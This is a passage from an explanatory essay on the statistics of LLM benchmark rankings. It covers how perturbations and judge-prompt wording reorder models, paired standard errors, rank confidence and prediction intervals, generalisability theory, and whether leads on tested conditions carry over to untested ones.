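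Two further tests show how poorly a model's rank can indicate its robustness. HumanEval asks a model to write short computer programs. When *Brittlebench* altered individual words in the instructions, for instance by splitting them, the models copied the broken words into their code and almost nothing ran. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 47.6 to 1.8 per cent and Qwen-32b from 37.2 to 0.9, so Llama stayed ahead. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen-32b led Llama by 65.1 to 53.8 per cent. With padding, Qwen fell to 20.5 per cent and Llama to 49.2, which put Llama ahead.

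In many evaluations one language model, the judge, scores the answers of others, and the rankings can also depend on how the judge's instructions are worded. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) wrote four paraphrases of each judge's instructions and had human annotators check that the paraphrases described the same task. The researchers then ranked four models using the original instructions and the paraphrases, with 100 samples per task.

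| Judging task | Mean tau | Paraphrases that changed the top model |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday dialogue, MT-Bench instructions | 1.00 | 0 of 4 |
| Dialogue with assigned personas, MT-Bench instructions | 0.80 | 2 of 4 |
| Dialogue about set topics | 0.83 | 1 of 4 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.64 | 2 of 4 |
| Correctness of answers on SQuAD v2 | 0.18 | 3 of 4 |

Subasic and colleagues found perfectly stable rankings only for everyday dialogue, although they describe the MT-Bench rankings as perfectly stable. On SQuAD v2, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third, and Qwen3.6-Plus anywhere from first to last. This instability is surprising because a judge can check each answer against a reference, which should make correctness easier to assess than the quality of a conversation.

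These reversals are evidence about the judge rather than the models it ranks, because only the judge's instructions changed. A model that lost first place had not become any worse at its task. Likewise, keeping first place under all five wordings would show that a model's lead didn't depend on the wording of the marking instructions. It wouldn't show that the model performs well when its own prompts are reworded.

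### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies measure changes in ranking, and both headline findings could describe the same behaviour. If two neighbours among six models swap places, the order has changed and tau falls to 0.87. The same swap among 34 models lowers tau only to 0.996. With so many models, nearly every alteration would swap some pair, so Lunardi and colleagues could probably have reported that paraphrasing changed the order in almost all cases.

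The spread of the scores affects the stability of the ranking just as much. Lunardi and colleagues' models averaged from 24 per cent, about what guessing earns, to 87 per cent. No plausible paraphrase will put the worst of these ahead of the best, and pairs that far apart push tau towards 1. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* shows the effect of spread within one study of 23 models. Twenty of them scored between 57 and 86 per cent on MMLU, while the same twenty scored between 84 and 94 on SQuAD, measured by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. A change that moves scores by a point or two will reorder more models on SQuAD because their scores are closer together.

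*Same Meaning, Different Scores* attributes the less stable rankings to the complexity of the tasks. Complexity may contribute, but the tests also differ greatly in size. A score of 80 per cent has a standard error of about 0.3 points on MMLU's 15,858 questions and about 1.3 points on 1,000 questions. On the smaller tests, a handful of questions can therefore change the order of closely matched models. The study can't separate the effect of size from that of complexity, because the largest benchmark also had the widest spread of scores.

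Evaluators could learn how much of the reordering is noise by running the unaltered test twice and comparing the two orders. *Brittlebench* ran each condition once, so its 63 per cent includes any changes a plain rerun would have produced. Subasic and colleagues reran their judges with the same instructions, and 89.8 per cent of the scores were identical. With reworded instructions, 32 per cent of yes-or-no judgments and 14 per cent of the others were identical. Random variation between runs can't explain such a large drop in identical scores, but with only 100 samples per task, the rankings of closely matched models could still be unreliable.

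The kind of alteration also matters, because some affect all the models about equally and others don't. *Brittlebench* compares the models' rankings using Spearman's correlation, which, like tau, is 1 for identical orders. Without solved examples, the average correlation was 0.91 after adding spaces around punctuation, between 0.84 and 0.89 after paraphrasing, 0.67 after padding with quotation marks and only 0.63 after padding with blank lines. The quotation marks lowered Qwen-32b's score by 4.6 points, Qwen-8b's by 16.5 and the smallest Llama model's by 21.6.

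Keeping first place is more informative when an alteration affects models unequally. Paraphrases lowered Qwen-32b's score by half a point at most and barely affected the models ranked just below it, so a rather more fragile model with the same original score would still have ranked first. With quotation marks, by contrast, a model with Qwen-32b's original score and Qwen-8b's loss would have fallen to about 65 per cent, behind Qwen-4b at 68.5. Qwen-32b's first place there is therefore evidence that it handles quotation marks better than Qwen-8b does, though the two models' actual losses show this more directly.

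### Whether accurate models are also consistent

If models become more robust as they get better at a task, the most accurate model will usually be the most robust too. This is a better argument for inferring robustness from a high rank, and it doesn't depend on the ranking staying the same when the test is altered.

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence for this in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They tested nine models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, which ranged from judging whether a film review is favourable to graduate-level science. Each question appeared in 24 configurations, which combined two wordings, two numbers of solved examples, three random-noise conditions (including no noise) and two settings for the randomness of the model's output. They measured each model's consistency across all 24. Accuracy explained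 92.4 per cent of the variance in consistency across the 54 combinations of model and dataset, and each extra point of accuracy went with 1.05 more points of consistency.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also checked that high accuracy alone doesn't produce this result. A model that answered correctly 97 per cent of the time, independently in each of the 24 configurations, would get all 24 right on only 48 per cent of the questions (0.97^24). On the film reviews, where every model was 95 to 97 per cent accurate, consistency was 81 to 94 per cent. They conclude that researchers can worry less about robustness as a separate property, because models will become robust as they master each task.

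The baseline, which assumes independent answers, is too easy to beat. Real questions differ in difficulty, so a model that gets one right in one configuration is likely to get it right in the others. If a model always answers the same half of the questions correctly and always gives the same wrong answers to the rest, its accuracy is 50 per cent and its consistency is 100 per cent, while the baseline predicts a consistency of practically zero.

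A more serious difficulty is that most of the variation is between easy and hard tasks. The models averaged 97 per cent on the film reviews and 45 per cent on the graduate-level science. Calculated from the published scores, differences between the six datasets account for about 87 per cent of the variance in accuracy. The 92.4 per cent therefore mostly reflects that all nine models were more consistent on easy tasks. A ranking compares models on the same task, where the link between accuracy and consistency can be much weaker. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but their consistency was 78 and 56 per cent, a gap too large to put down to chance with 100 questions.

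Within a task, models that perform better are sometimes also more robust. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also draw on ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, which measures robustness by how little a model's score on each question varies. Across 14 models, the correlation between performance and robustness is 0.98 on one of its datasets, WikiTableQuestions, and −0.11 on another, FinQA. The negative figure is due to one model, Llama 3.1 8B, which answered only 4 per cent of the FinQA questions correctly but had the highest robustness score, presumably because it failed however the question was presented. Without it, the correlation is 0.61.

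Lunardi and colleagues found a similar split by size. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the correlation between accuracy and consistency was 0.79. Among smaller models it was −0.51, so the less accurate ones tended to be more consistent. They suggest that weak models may repeat an answer, but say this doesn't explain why the models that do this most are so often wrong.

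Six of the small models scored between 22 and 27 per cent on every benchmark, and four of those six had identical scores on all of them to the nearest percentage point. Such scores would be expected if each model always picked the same option out of four. Models that did this would be perfectly consistent, which would explain at least part of the negative correlation. First-placed models are seldom this inaccurate, so the positive correlation for large models is more relevant to claims about a leader.

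Scores near chance also complicate the claim in *Same Meaning, Different Scores* that larger models can be less robust. On MMLU, the correlation between a model's size and the points it lost when words were replaced with synonyms was 0.84, but a model that is barely better than guessing has few points to lose. GPT-OSS-120b lost 9.7 points and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B lost 7.0. Guessing earns 25 per cent on MMLU, and the larger model lost a smaller share of its accuracy above that level, 16 per cent compared with 21 per cent.

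Ashury-Tahan and colleagues left out closed models because of the cost, so it is unclear whether their result extends to the commercial systems that often lead rankings. *Brittlebench* includes two of them. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.6 per cent on the unaltered questions, and GPT-5, with its reasoning set to minimal, scored 74.0. Rearranging the sentences lowered Claude's score by 0.4 points and GPT-5's by 5.7. The more accurate model was again the steadier one, but two models are too few to establish a pattern, and nobody could have predicted so large a difference from their original scores.

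When more accurate models also tend to be more consistent, a leading model's high accuracy is evidence that it is robust, but the original test already measured that accuracy. Ranking first again on reworded questions adds evidence only to the extent that a robust model is more likely to do so than one that isn't robust. Evaluators who have run the reworded tests have each model's answers, so they can calculate its consistency directly instead of inferring it from its rank.

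## Whether the lead exceeds chance and how far related conditions count separately

In the invented example, model A scored 72% and model B 70% on 1,000 newly written questions. Those questions are a sample of the ones that could have been written on the same subjects, and another sample would have given slightly different scores. Whether chance could have produced A's lead of 2 percentage points depends on how many questions only one of the two models answered correctly.

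Suppose both models were right on 59 per cent of the questions and both were wrong on 17 per cent. A alone was right on 13 per cent, and B alone on 11 per cent. Only the questions on which they disagreed affect the lead. If *a* and *b* are the shares that A alone and B alone got right, and *n* is the number of questions, then:

standard error of the lead = √[(a + b − (a − b)²) / n]

The standard error is the typical distance between the observed lead and the lead over all questions of this kind. Here it is √(0.2396 / 1,000), or about 1.5 points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed lead, from −1 to 5 points. The interval includes negative values, so B could be the better model even though A ranked first on the new questions.

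This calculation is a paired comparison because it compares the models question by question. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions would give a standard error of 2.0 points and an interval from −2 to 6. That interval is too wide because it includes chance variation that affects both models. For example, an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores and leaves the lead much the same.

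Pairing narrows the interval most when two models give similar answers. If A alone had been right on 3 per cent of the questions and B alone on 1 per cent, the lead would again be 2 points, but the interval would run from 0.8 to 3.2 and A's first place would be secure. The unpaired calculation gives the same wide interval in both cases. A reader who sees only "72" and "70" can't tell which case applies, so developers should publish the models' answers, or at least the share of questions that each model alone got right.

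A's leads of 12, 7 and 5 points on the original, reworded and reordered questions are too large to be due to the choice of questions, however often the models disagreed. Its 3-point lead on the questions with typing errors is borderline. If the models disagreed on those as often as on the new questions, the interval for the lead would run from about 0 to 6 points. Chance could therefore explain two of A's five first places, those on the questions with typing errors and on the new questions.

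MiniMax's comparison is weaker still. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so M2.5's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 was about four tasks in Droid (0.8 points) and about one in OpenCode. Even if the models had differed on only four tasks in Droid, all in M2.5's favour, two equally good models would produce a split that one-sided one time in eight.

### Many rivals and the winner's score

When a model is compared with many rivals, some differences will look significant by chance. Suppose A is exactly as good as 20 other models, and we test it against each of them with a 5 per cent risk of a false result. On average, one test will show a false difference. The chance of at least one would be 64 per cent if the tests were independent. They aren't quite independent, because they all use A's answers, but the risk is still far above 5 per cent. Statisticians therefore make each test stricter, so that the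 chance of any false result stays at the chosen level.

Luck also tends to inflate the winner's score, as it does with the rating of a version picked from many on Chatbot Arena. Suppose several equally good models answer 1,000 questions and disagree with each other as often as A and B do. On average, the winner's score will be about 0.9 points above its true accuracy with three models, and about 2 points above with 20. Even two equally good models would finish 1.2 points apart on average by luck alone.

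This excess disappears when one model is far enough ahead to win regardless of luck, as A is on the original test. When the models are close, a fair estimate of the winner's accuracy requires questions that were not used to choose the winner.

### Rank confidence intervals

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, use pairwise tests to work out which ranks a model could truly have in a tested condition. The method, which Sture Holm proved valid in 2013, has four steps:

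1. For each pair of models, divide the average lead by its standard error and convert the result into a p-value. This is the chance of seeing a lead at least that large if the leading model were no better than the other.
2. For the model of interest, take the tests of whether each rival is worse and sort their p-values from smallest to largest. With *K* rivals and a permitted error of α, compare the smallest with α/K, the next with α/(K − 1), and so on until the last, which is compared with α. Stop at the first p-value that is above its threshold. The rivals that passed before then count as shown to be worse.
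3. Do the same with the tests of whether each rival is better.
4. Count the rivals in each group:

best possible rank = 1 + rivals shown to be better

worst possible rank = number of models − rivals shown to be worse

For a 95 per cent interval, α is 0.025 in each direction. On the new questions, A has two rivals, B and C. Its lead of 12 points over C gives a p-value close to zero, well under the first threshold of 0.0125. Its lead over B gives a p-value of about 0.10, above the second threshold of 0.025. Only C is shown to be worse than A, and neither rival is shown to be better, so the interval for A's rank is 1 to 2. B's interval is also 1 to 2, and C's contains only 3.

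Holm's correction makes it only slightly harder to show that a clear winner's lead exceeds chance. With 20 rivals, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.00125, but it usually comes from comparing the winner with a weak rival that it beats easily. The comparison with the closest rival usually comes last, where the threshold is the ordinary 0.025.

The 95 per cent guarantee applies only to a model chosen before seeing the results. To cover whichever model comes first, Neuhof and Benjamini recommend intervals that are valid for all the models at once, which means correcting for every pairwise test together. These intervals are usually wider.

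The bootstrap is a simpler and common alternative. It draws many new samples from the existing questions, with repeats allowed, ranks the models on each sample and reports the middle 95 per cent of each model's ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini compared the bootstrap with pairwise tests in simulations of 10 or 30 models whose true scores they knew. When some models were tied, the bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks only 66 per cent of the time, averaged over target levels of 90, 95 and 98 per cent. The intervals from pairwise tests contained them 98 per cent of the time.

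With 30 models, some of them tied, the bootstrap succeeded about 57 per cent of the time against a target of 95 per cent, and increasing the observations per model from 10 to 200 made little difference. Each resample puts the tied models in some order, and that order tends to reflect chance differences in the original data.

Part of the failure comes from a strict definition. If ten models are tied for first place, Neuhof and Benjamini give each of them every rank from 1 to 10, and an interval succeeds only if it contains all ten ranks. This definition suits a claim of first place, because a model tied with nine others shouldn't count as the sole winner, though someone who wanted a single plausible rank might find it harsh.

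The bootstrap works well when there are no ties, covering the true ranks 98 per cent of the time. The pairwise method covers them 99.9 per cent of the time, but its intervals are wider than they need to be. Because nobody knows beforehand whether the leading models are tied, the pairwise method is the safer choice for a claim about first place.

Some first places are unlikely to be due to chance. Using votes on 45 models from Arena, Neuhof and Benjamini found that the interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro's rank contained only first place. OpenAI's o3, in second place, could have ranked anywhere from second to seventh.

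### What counts as one observation

The width of an interval also depends on what the evaluator counts as separate evidence. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, examined this with 15 models on MMLU. They used 100 questions from each of its 57 subjects, with results for each question under 100 prompts, which gave 570,000 answers per model.

A hundred answers to the same question under different prompts aren't 100 separate tests of knowledge. Treating every answer as a separate observation made the differences between models look very precise, and the models separated clearly. Averaging each model's results within a subject and treating the 57 subjects as the observations gave intervals that overlapped. Three models, for example, could each have ranked fourth.

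They then treated the prompts as the observations, and the models separated clearly again. A random sample of 57 prompts gave consistent results, so the separation was not due to having more prompts than subjects. Model rankings varied more between subjects than between prompts. Staying first under 100 prompts is therefore an easier test for a model than staying first in new subjects.

In 27 of the 57 subjects, at least 14 of the 15 models could have been among the top three, so first place in one of those subjects is almost no evidence that a model is better. Neuhof and Benjamini also repeated the analysis treating differences of less than 2 percentage points as unimportant in practice. The intervals then overlapped even when every answer counted separately, so a lead that is too large to be due to chance can still be too small to be useful.

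The kind of request can matter too. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) estimated the ranks of ten models in each of ten categories of request, using part of an Arena dataset of about 140,000 votes. Their statistical model lets each language model's chance of winning a vote depend on the category. Four models came first in at least one category, but in nine of the ten categories the 95 per cent interval for the top model's rank included lower ranks. In mathematics, for example, Qwen-Max ranked first with an interval from 1 to 7.

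The exception was Grok-4, whose interval on requests that demanded specific answers contained only first place. But the study reports 100 such intervals, one for each model in each category, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. Around five errors would be unsurprising, so a reader who picks out the most striking interval may be picking one of them.

The evidence that rankings change between categories is stronger. Qwen-Max's rank interval was 1 to 4 for code and 6 to 10 for specific answers, and Grok-4's was 6 to 10 for problem solving. But these are estimates for requests with a single category label, and many real requests have several. The estimates depend on the votes and on Avelar Menendez and colleagues' assumption that the effects of the labels add together.

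### How much luck the conditions share

Suppose three equally good models are compared under five conditions, and chance affects each condition independently. The probability that a particular model ranks first in all five is (1/3)⁵, so the probability that any one of the three does is 3 × (1/3)⁵, or about 1.2 per cent. Ranking first in all five would then be good evidence that the models are not equally good.

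At the other extreme, chance affects all five conditions in the same way. Whichever model wins the first condition always wins the other four too, even though no model is better than the others.

Most sets of variants lie between these extremes. With two equal models, the chance that one of them ranks first in all five conditions is 6 per cent if luck is independent across conditions, and about 58 per cent if the luck in any two conditions has a correlation of 0.8.

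One way to express this is the effective number of conditions, which is the number of independent conditions that would give an equally precise average. For *k* conditions with a correlation *r* between each pair:

effective number of conditions = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Five conditions with a correlation of r = 0.8 count as 5/4.2, or about 1.2, independent conditions. Adding more conditions barely raises this number, because it can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 here. If the 40 conditions in *COD10K-C* had this correlation, they would count as 1.24 independent conditions.

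The correlation in this formula is between the chance errors in A's lead in the two conditions, not between the models' scores. Scores can be highly correlated across conditions because some models are better than others. To estimate the right correlation, evaluators can give each question in each condition +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise, then correlate the two lists.

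When variants are made from the same questions, much of the luck in a model's score usually carries over between them. If the original 1,000 questions happen to include many on topics model A is good at, so do the reworded, reordered and misspelled versions. Rewording can remove luck that came from a particular phrasing, but not luck in the choice of topics.

Using the same questions in each condition gives a more precise estimate of the drop in a model's score, because the difficulty of the questions largely cancels when we subtract one score from the other. An evaluator should therefore reuse questions to measure robustness, but needs new ones to confirm that A is better than B.

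In the invented example, four of the five conditions use the same questions. If the chance errors in those four have a correlation of 0.8, together they count as about 1.2 independent conditions. The newly written questions are the only separate check, and A's lead on them has not been shown to exceed chance. But chance is a poor explanation for the fall in A's lead from 12 points to 2, because the standard error of that change is about 2 points.

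### Reliability for ranking and for absolute scores

Generalisability theory, which comes from educational testing, offers a way to separate these sources of variation. It was developed for cases such as several examiners marking the same pupils, and it splits each score into parts. For language models, the split could be:

score = overall average + model + question + condition + (model × question) + (model × condition) + (question × condition) + remainder

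The "model" part is how much better or worse a model is than average. The "condition" part is how much easier or harder a condition is for all the models. The "model × condition" part is how much a condition helps or hurts one model more than the others. Evaluators estimate how much each part varies, then calculate:

reliability = variance due to the model / (variance due to the model + error variance)

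Reliability is 1 when differences between scores reflect only differences between models, and 0 when they reflect none. What counts as error depends on how someone will use the scores. For ranking, only the parts that affect some models more than others matter:

ranking error = (model × question) / questions + (model × condition) / conditions + remainder / (questions × conditions)

Each term in brackets is the variance of that part. For absolute scores, the error also includes variation from questions and conditions that affects every model equally.

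The table applies this to two earlier examples, the one in which every model loses 30 points on a variant and the full set of invented scores. Both calculations use average scores rather than individual answers, and give the reliability of a single condition.

| | Variance due to model | Variance due to condition | Model × condition and remainder | Reliability for ranking | Reliability for absolute scores |
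|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every model loses 30 points | 57 | 450 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Invented scores, five conditions | 42 | 36 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.51 |

In the first case the order never changes, so reliability for ranking is perfect. But a score of 62 could come from an excellent model in the hard condition or a poor one in the easy condition, so reliability for absolute scores is close to zero. In the second case, reliability for ranking is still 0.90, even though A's accuracy fell by 20 points on the new questions. High reliability for ranking is therefore no evidence that any model is robust. These figures are rough because there are only three models, but the gap between the two kinds of reliability doesn't depend on their exact values.

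*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between human and automated judges. Four language models and experts with psychiatric training rated replies to 1,000 people seeking mental health support. On empathy, GPT-4o's ratings had a reliability of 0.835 for ranking the models that wrote the replies, but only 0.288 for absolute scores. GPT-4o put the models in much the same order as the experts did but scored them about 0.8 points higher on a five-point scale. A clinic could use these ratings to help choose between models, but not to check whether a model met a minimum standard of empathy.

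Even the ranking result is uncertain because GPT-4o rated only nine models, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.33 to 0.89. GPT-4o's reliability for ranking models on safety was 0.48. Badawi and colleagues suggest that judging safety may require expertise that language models lack. Reliability may also be low because the experts gave every model between 4.46 and 4.96 for safety. When models differ so little, even small disagreements between judges make reliability low.

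### Why more questions may not help

Large tests scored by automated judges can also be unreliable. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) applied generalisability theory to 350,000 scores from language-model judges. For three of the four sets of questions, Anand tested 14 models with three prompt set-ups each, making 42 systems. Nine judges scored each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5.

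A judge can be treated as a condition, since one judge may favour a particular system more than another judge does. With a single judge, the ranking error includes the whole of this system × judge variance. Adding questions shrinks the other terms towards zero but leaves this one unchanged, so reliability can't exceed:

ceiling with one judge = system variance / (system variance + system × judge variance)

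The table gives Anand's ceilings for four sets of open-ended requests. It also gives the number of judges needed to reach a reliability of 0.8, a conventional standard, with 30 questions and three runs. Anand chose the questions in the screened set because they separated systems well.

| Questions | Ceiling, nine judges | Judges needed | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
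| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |
| Screened set | 0.746 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 |

The results depend heavily on which judges are included. The panel of nine has a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate of another judge, which few people would choose for a real evaluation, so Anand treats the six current judges as the main panel. With those six, three of the four ceilings are above 0.8. The estimate for MT-Bench is 0.798, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.68 to 0.87, so Anand's claim that a single judge still can't reach 0.8 there is too definite.

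The scoring format also matters. When Anand replaced his general instructions with MT-Bench's own, the ceiling on matched material rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3. MT-Bench's format has different wording, a scale from 1 to 10 and reference answers for some questions. These all changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

Asking judges which of two answers was better, instead of asking for a score, raised the ceiling to 0.986. This test included only 11 systems after incomplete results were removed, but the lower end of its interval, 0.934, is still above every ceiling in the table. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. That difference is larger than the median improvement of 7.0 points in the 53 published win-rate comparisons that Anand collected, so evaluators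 who use this format need to try both orders.

A ceiling matters only if the claim is meant to apply to other judges. If a developer claims only that one judge prefers A's answers, disagreement with other judges is irrelevant, and more questions keep making the result more precise. But most developers want to claim that A's answers are better, which other competent judges should be able to confirm.

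Extra judges and extra runs can also be less independent than they look. In a separate test with open-weight judges, Anand found that disagreement was 2.17 times as large between model families as within them, so five judges from one family may count as fewer than five independent judges. His repeated runs initially failed because the software that handled his requests had stored the first responses and returned identical copies for 99.8 per cent of the repeats, which made the judges look almost perfectly consistent.

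The same algebra applies to wording, input quality or any other feature of the conditions. A's leads over B in the five invented conditions were 12, 7, 5, 3 and 2 points, which have a standard deviation of about 4. Suppose that A's true lead varies this much across the conditions a buyer cares about, and that the models disagree on 24 per cent of questions, as before. If each condition uses different questions, the standard error of A's average lead, in percentage points, is roughly:

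√(16 / conditions + 2,400 / total questions)

| Test | Total questions | Standard error of A's average lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 condition, 1,000 questions | 1,000 | 4.3 points |
| 1 condition, 100,000 questions | 100,000 | 4.0 points |
| 5 conditions, 200 questions each | 1,000 | 2.4 points |
| 5 conditions, 1,000 questions each | 5,000 | 1.9 points |
| 20 conditions, 50 questions each | 1,000 | 1.8 points |

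Asking a hundred times as many questions in one condition barely reduces the error. Spreading the original 1,000 questions over 20 conditions cuts the error by more than half, and gives a slightly more precise estimate than 5,000 questions in five conditions.

That gain requires 20 conditions that affect the lead in different ways. If one language model writes 20 paraphrases in much the same style, the effective number of conditions could be close to one again. The calculation also applies only to A's lead averaged over conditions like those tested, and doesn't guarantee that A will rank first in the next one. A rank prediction interval gives the range of ranks to expect there.

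## Generalisation from tested to untested conditions

People who read that a model generalises better than its rivals want to know how it will do on untested cases. The easiest of these are new questions written by the same method and on the same subjects as the tested ones. Data from another source, such as a different hospital's X-rays, are harder. New kinds of task are harder still, as when a model that does well on exam questions has to repair software.

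A claim about any of these needs to state its population, the full set of cases it covers. Examples are "questions that this team would write for this syllabus" and "requests that this firm's customers will send in 2027". "The real world" isn't a population in this sense, because nobody could draw a sample from it. Claims about new kinds of task are usually the vaguest, because no list of all tasks exists.

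In the invented example, only the newly written questions are relevant to any of these claims, and no condition uses another source or a new kind of task. The only evidence that A generalises better than B is therefore its 2-point lead on those questions, which chance could explain.

"Superior" is also ambiguous. It can mean a higher score on new cases, as in *AIFIND*, or a smaller gap between familiar and new cases. On the newly written questions, A has the higher score, but B has the smaller gap. A buyer normally wants the higher score, while a researcher testing whether a training method teaches general rules will find the gap more useful.

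### How much a run of wins proves

Suppose evaluators draw *n* conditions at random from a population, and a model ranks first in all of them. If it would lose in a share *q* of the whole population, its chance of winning all *n* is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest share of losses that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that brings this chance down to 5 per cent:

largest plausible share of losses = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

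| Conditions won, out of the same number tested | Largest plausible share of losses |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

A model that wins in five conditions out of five could thus still lose in 45 per cent of the population. A model that wins on all four unseen collections in *AIFIND* could still lose on more than half of all such collections, and one that wins in both of MiniMax's harnesses could lose in more than three-quarters of harnesses. To bring the figure below 5 per cent, a model needs to win in 59 conditions out of 59, or in 92 out of 93.

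These figures are worst cases rather than best guesses. If every share of conditions lost seemed equally likely beforehand, A's chance of winning a sixth condition after winning five would be 6/7, or 86 per cent. The sizes of the leads give a similar estimate. If A's leads over B follow a normal distribution across the population of conditions, the five observed leads give A about a 13 per cent chance of losing to B in the next one. Under either assumption A is likely to win the next condition, but that doesn't support the words "in all settings".

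The leads also have to be too large to be due to chance, and only three of A's five clearly were. With three clear wins in five tests, A could plausibly fail to win clearly in as many as 81 per cent of conditions.

### Rank prediction intervals

The calculation above counts only first places. Neuhof and Benjamini, whose rank confidence intervals describe the tested conditions, also developed a rank prediction interval for a condition that nobody has tested yet. It takes four steps:

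1. Find the model's rank confidence interval in each of the *N* tested conditions.
2. List the best possible ranks from all the conditions in order, and list the worst possible ranks separately.
3. Choose a permitted miss rate α, and count in from the good end of the list of best ranks and from the bad end of the list of worst ranks. The position to stop at is (N + 1) × α / 2, rounded down.
4. Report the range between the two ranks found.

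The method assumes that the new condition comes from the same distribution as the tested ones. The new result is then equally likely to take any rank among the results. With five tested conditions and one new one, the new condition has a one-in-six chance of giving the best result and a one-in-six chance of giving the worst. An interval from the best to the worst of the five tested results can therefore miss the new result a third of the time.

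With five conditions, no informative two-sided interval can have a guaranteed miss rate below one-third. If α is lower than that, the position in step 3 rounds down to zero, and the interval has to include every rank. The rank confidence intervals may also be wrong, and their error rate adds to the miss rate. If that error rate is 5 per cent, the guaranteed coverage for five conditions is about 62 per cent. A's interval would run from rank 1 to rank 2, because B could be the better model on the new questions.

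Defending a claim of first place requires a limit only on the worst rank. By the same reasoning, a one-sided interval from five conditions has a miss rate of one in six, before adding the error of the confidence intervals. Reducing this part of the miss rate to 5 per cent takes 19 conditions, or 39 for a two-sided interval.

A prediction interval needs only 19 wins, rather than 59, because its guarantee is weaker. It is right about the next condition at the stated rate when averaged over all the samples of conditions that evaluators might have drawn. The 59 wins put an upper limit on the share of losses in the whole population, with 95 per cent confidence.

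For TabArena, with 44 models and 51 datasets, Neuhof and Benjamini permitted a miss rate of 50 per cent between datasets and 5 per cent within them, so their intervals carry a guarantee of only 45 per cent, compared with the usual 95 per cent. In their simulations, adding tasks did not narrow the intervals. More tasks give a better estimate of how much a model's rank varies, but they don't reduce that variation.

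### Conditions as a sample

Both calculations treat the tested conditions as a random sample, but developers rarely choose them that way. *The generalizability crisis* (Yarkoni, 2022) argues that psychology has a similar problem. Psychologists usually treat the people in an experiment as a sample but the materials, such as a video or word list, as fixed. Their statistics then apply to new people but not to new materials, although they word their conclusions as if they applied to both. A benchmark with 1,000 questions and five variants has the same weakness if the analysis accounts for chance in which questions were chosen but not in which variants were.

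*STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for methods that learn from tables containing text, treats its datasets as a sample from a larger population. By comparing rankings from separate subsets, it estimates that two independent benchmarks of 54 datasets each would agree with a Kendall's tau of about 0.86, ranking about 7 per cent of pairs of methods in opposite orders. One such benchmark should agree more closely with the ranking over the whole population, because the population ranking has no sampling error. However, that population includes only the kinds of datasets that the benchmark's collection method would tend to find.

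The formulas can still be applied to hand-picked variants, but the results don't describe any population. Developers may have picked variants that were easy to make, that earlier papers had used, or that suited their model. A fixed list of variants also can't support a claim about conditions chosen by an adversary, who will look for conditions that aren't on the list.

Choosing a model because it won has a similar effect. As with rank confidence intervals, the guarantees cover only a model chosen in advance. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions, each of which would win in only half of all conditions. If their results are independent, there is a 47 per cent chance that at least one version wins five out of five. The developer could then announce, with "95 per cent confidence", that this version loses in at most 45 per cent of conditions, when it actually loses in 50 per cent. Testing the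 chosen version on a fresh draw of conditions would restore the guarantee.

A claim about untested conditions can be reasonable without a random sample of them. Nobody can sample the faked faces that will circulate next year, so predicting how a detector will handle them requires some other reason to expect a similar result. One good reason is the close relation between image classifiers' scores on old and rebuilt tests. But confidence then comes from that relation and from how similar the new case is, and ranking first in more of the tested conditions adds little to it.

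### When rankings carry over to other data

A ranking of models sometimes stays much the same when the source of the test data changes. *SHELF* (2026) ranked 24 text-embedding models by how well they sorted library material by subject, first on its own synthetic collection and then on two natural ones. In an early comparison with fewer models, the synthetic ranking correlated at 0.88 and 0.78 with the natural rankings, which correlated at 0.96 with each other. Before testing three other forms of the task, the researchers wrote down how much agreement would count as success, so that they couldn't lower the threshold afterwards.

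In cybersecurity, by contrast, two benchmarks of the same skills rank models very differently. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* compared how CTI-Bench and AthenaBench rank the same ten models. Tau between the two rankings was 0.29 for scoring the severity of software vulnerabilities and 0.24 for identifying attackers, and some models moved by five places on the vulnerability task. The benchmarks also use different rules to extract and mark answers, so a model's lead on one may be due to the marking as much as to its skill at the task.

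The people who write the prompts are another source of variation. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used English prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million real requests to OpenAI's models. They built 192 pairings in which the training and test prompts came from different months, user groups or places. For each pairing, they trained one copy of a small language model on the mismatched prompts and another on prompts like those in the test. GPT-4o then judged which copy answered better.

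The copy with mismatched training lost 73 per cent of these comparisons on average, and 88 per cent when the training and test prompts came from different groups of users. Seegmiller and Preum describe the 73 per cent as a performance drop, which is easy to misread as a fall in accuracy. It is the share of head-to-head comparisons lost, and each loss could have been narrow. Two equally good copies would each lose half the comparisons, or a little less if some were ties.

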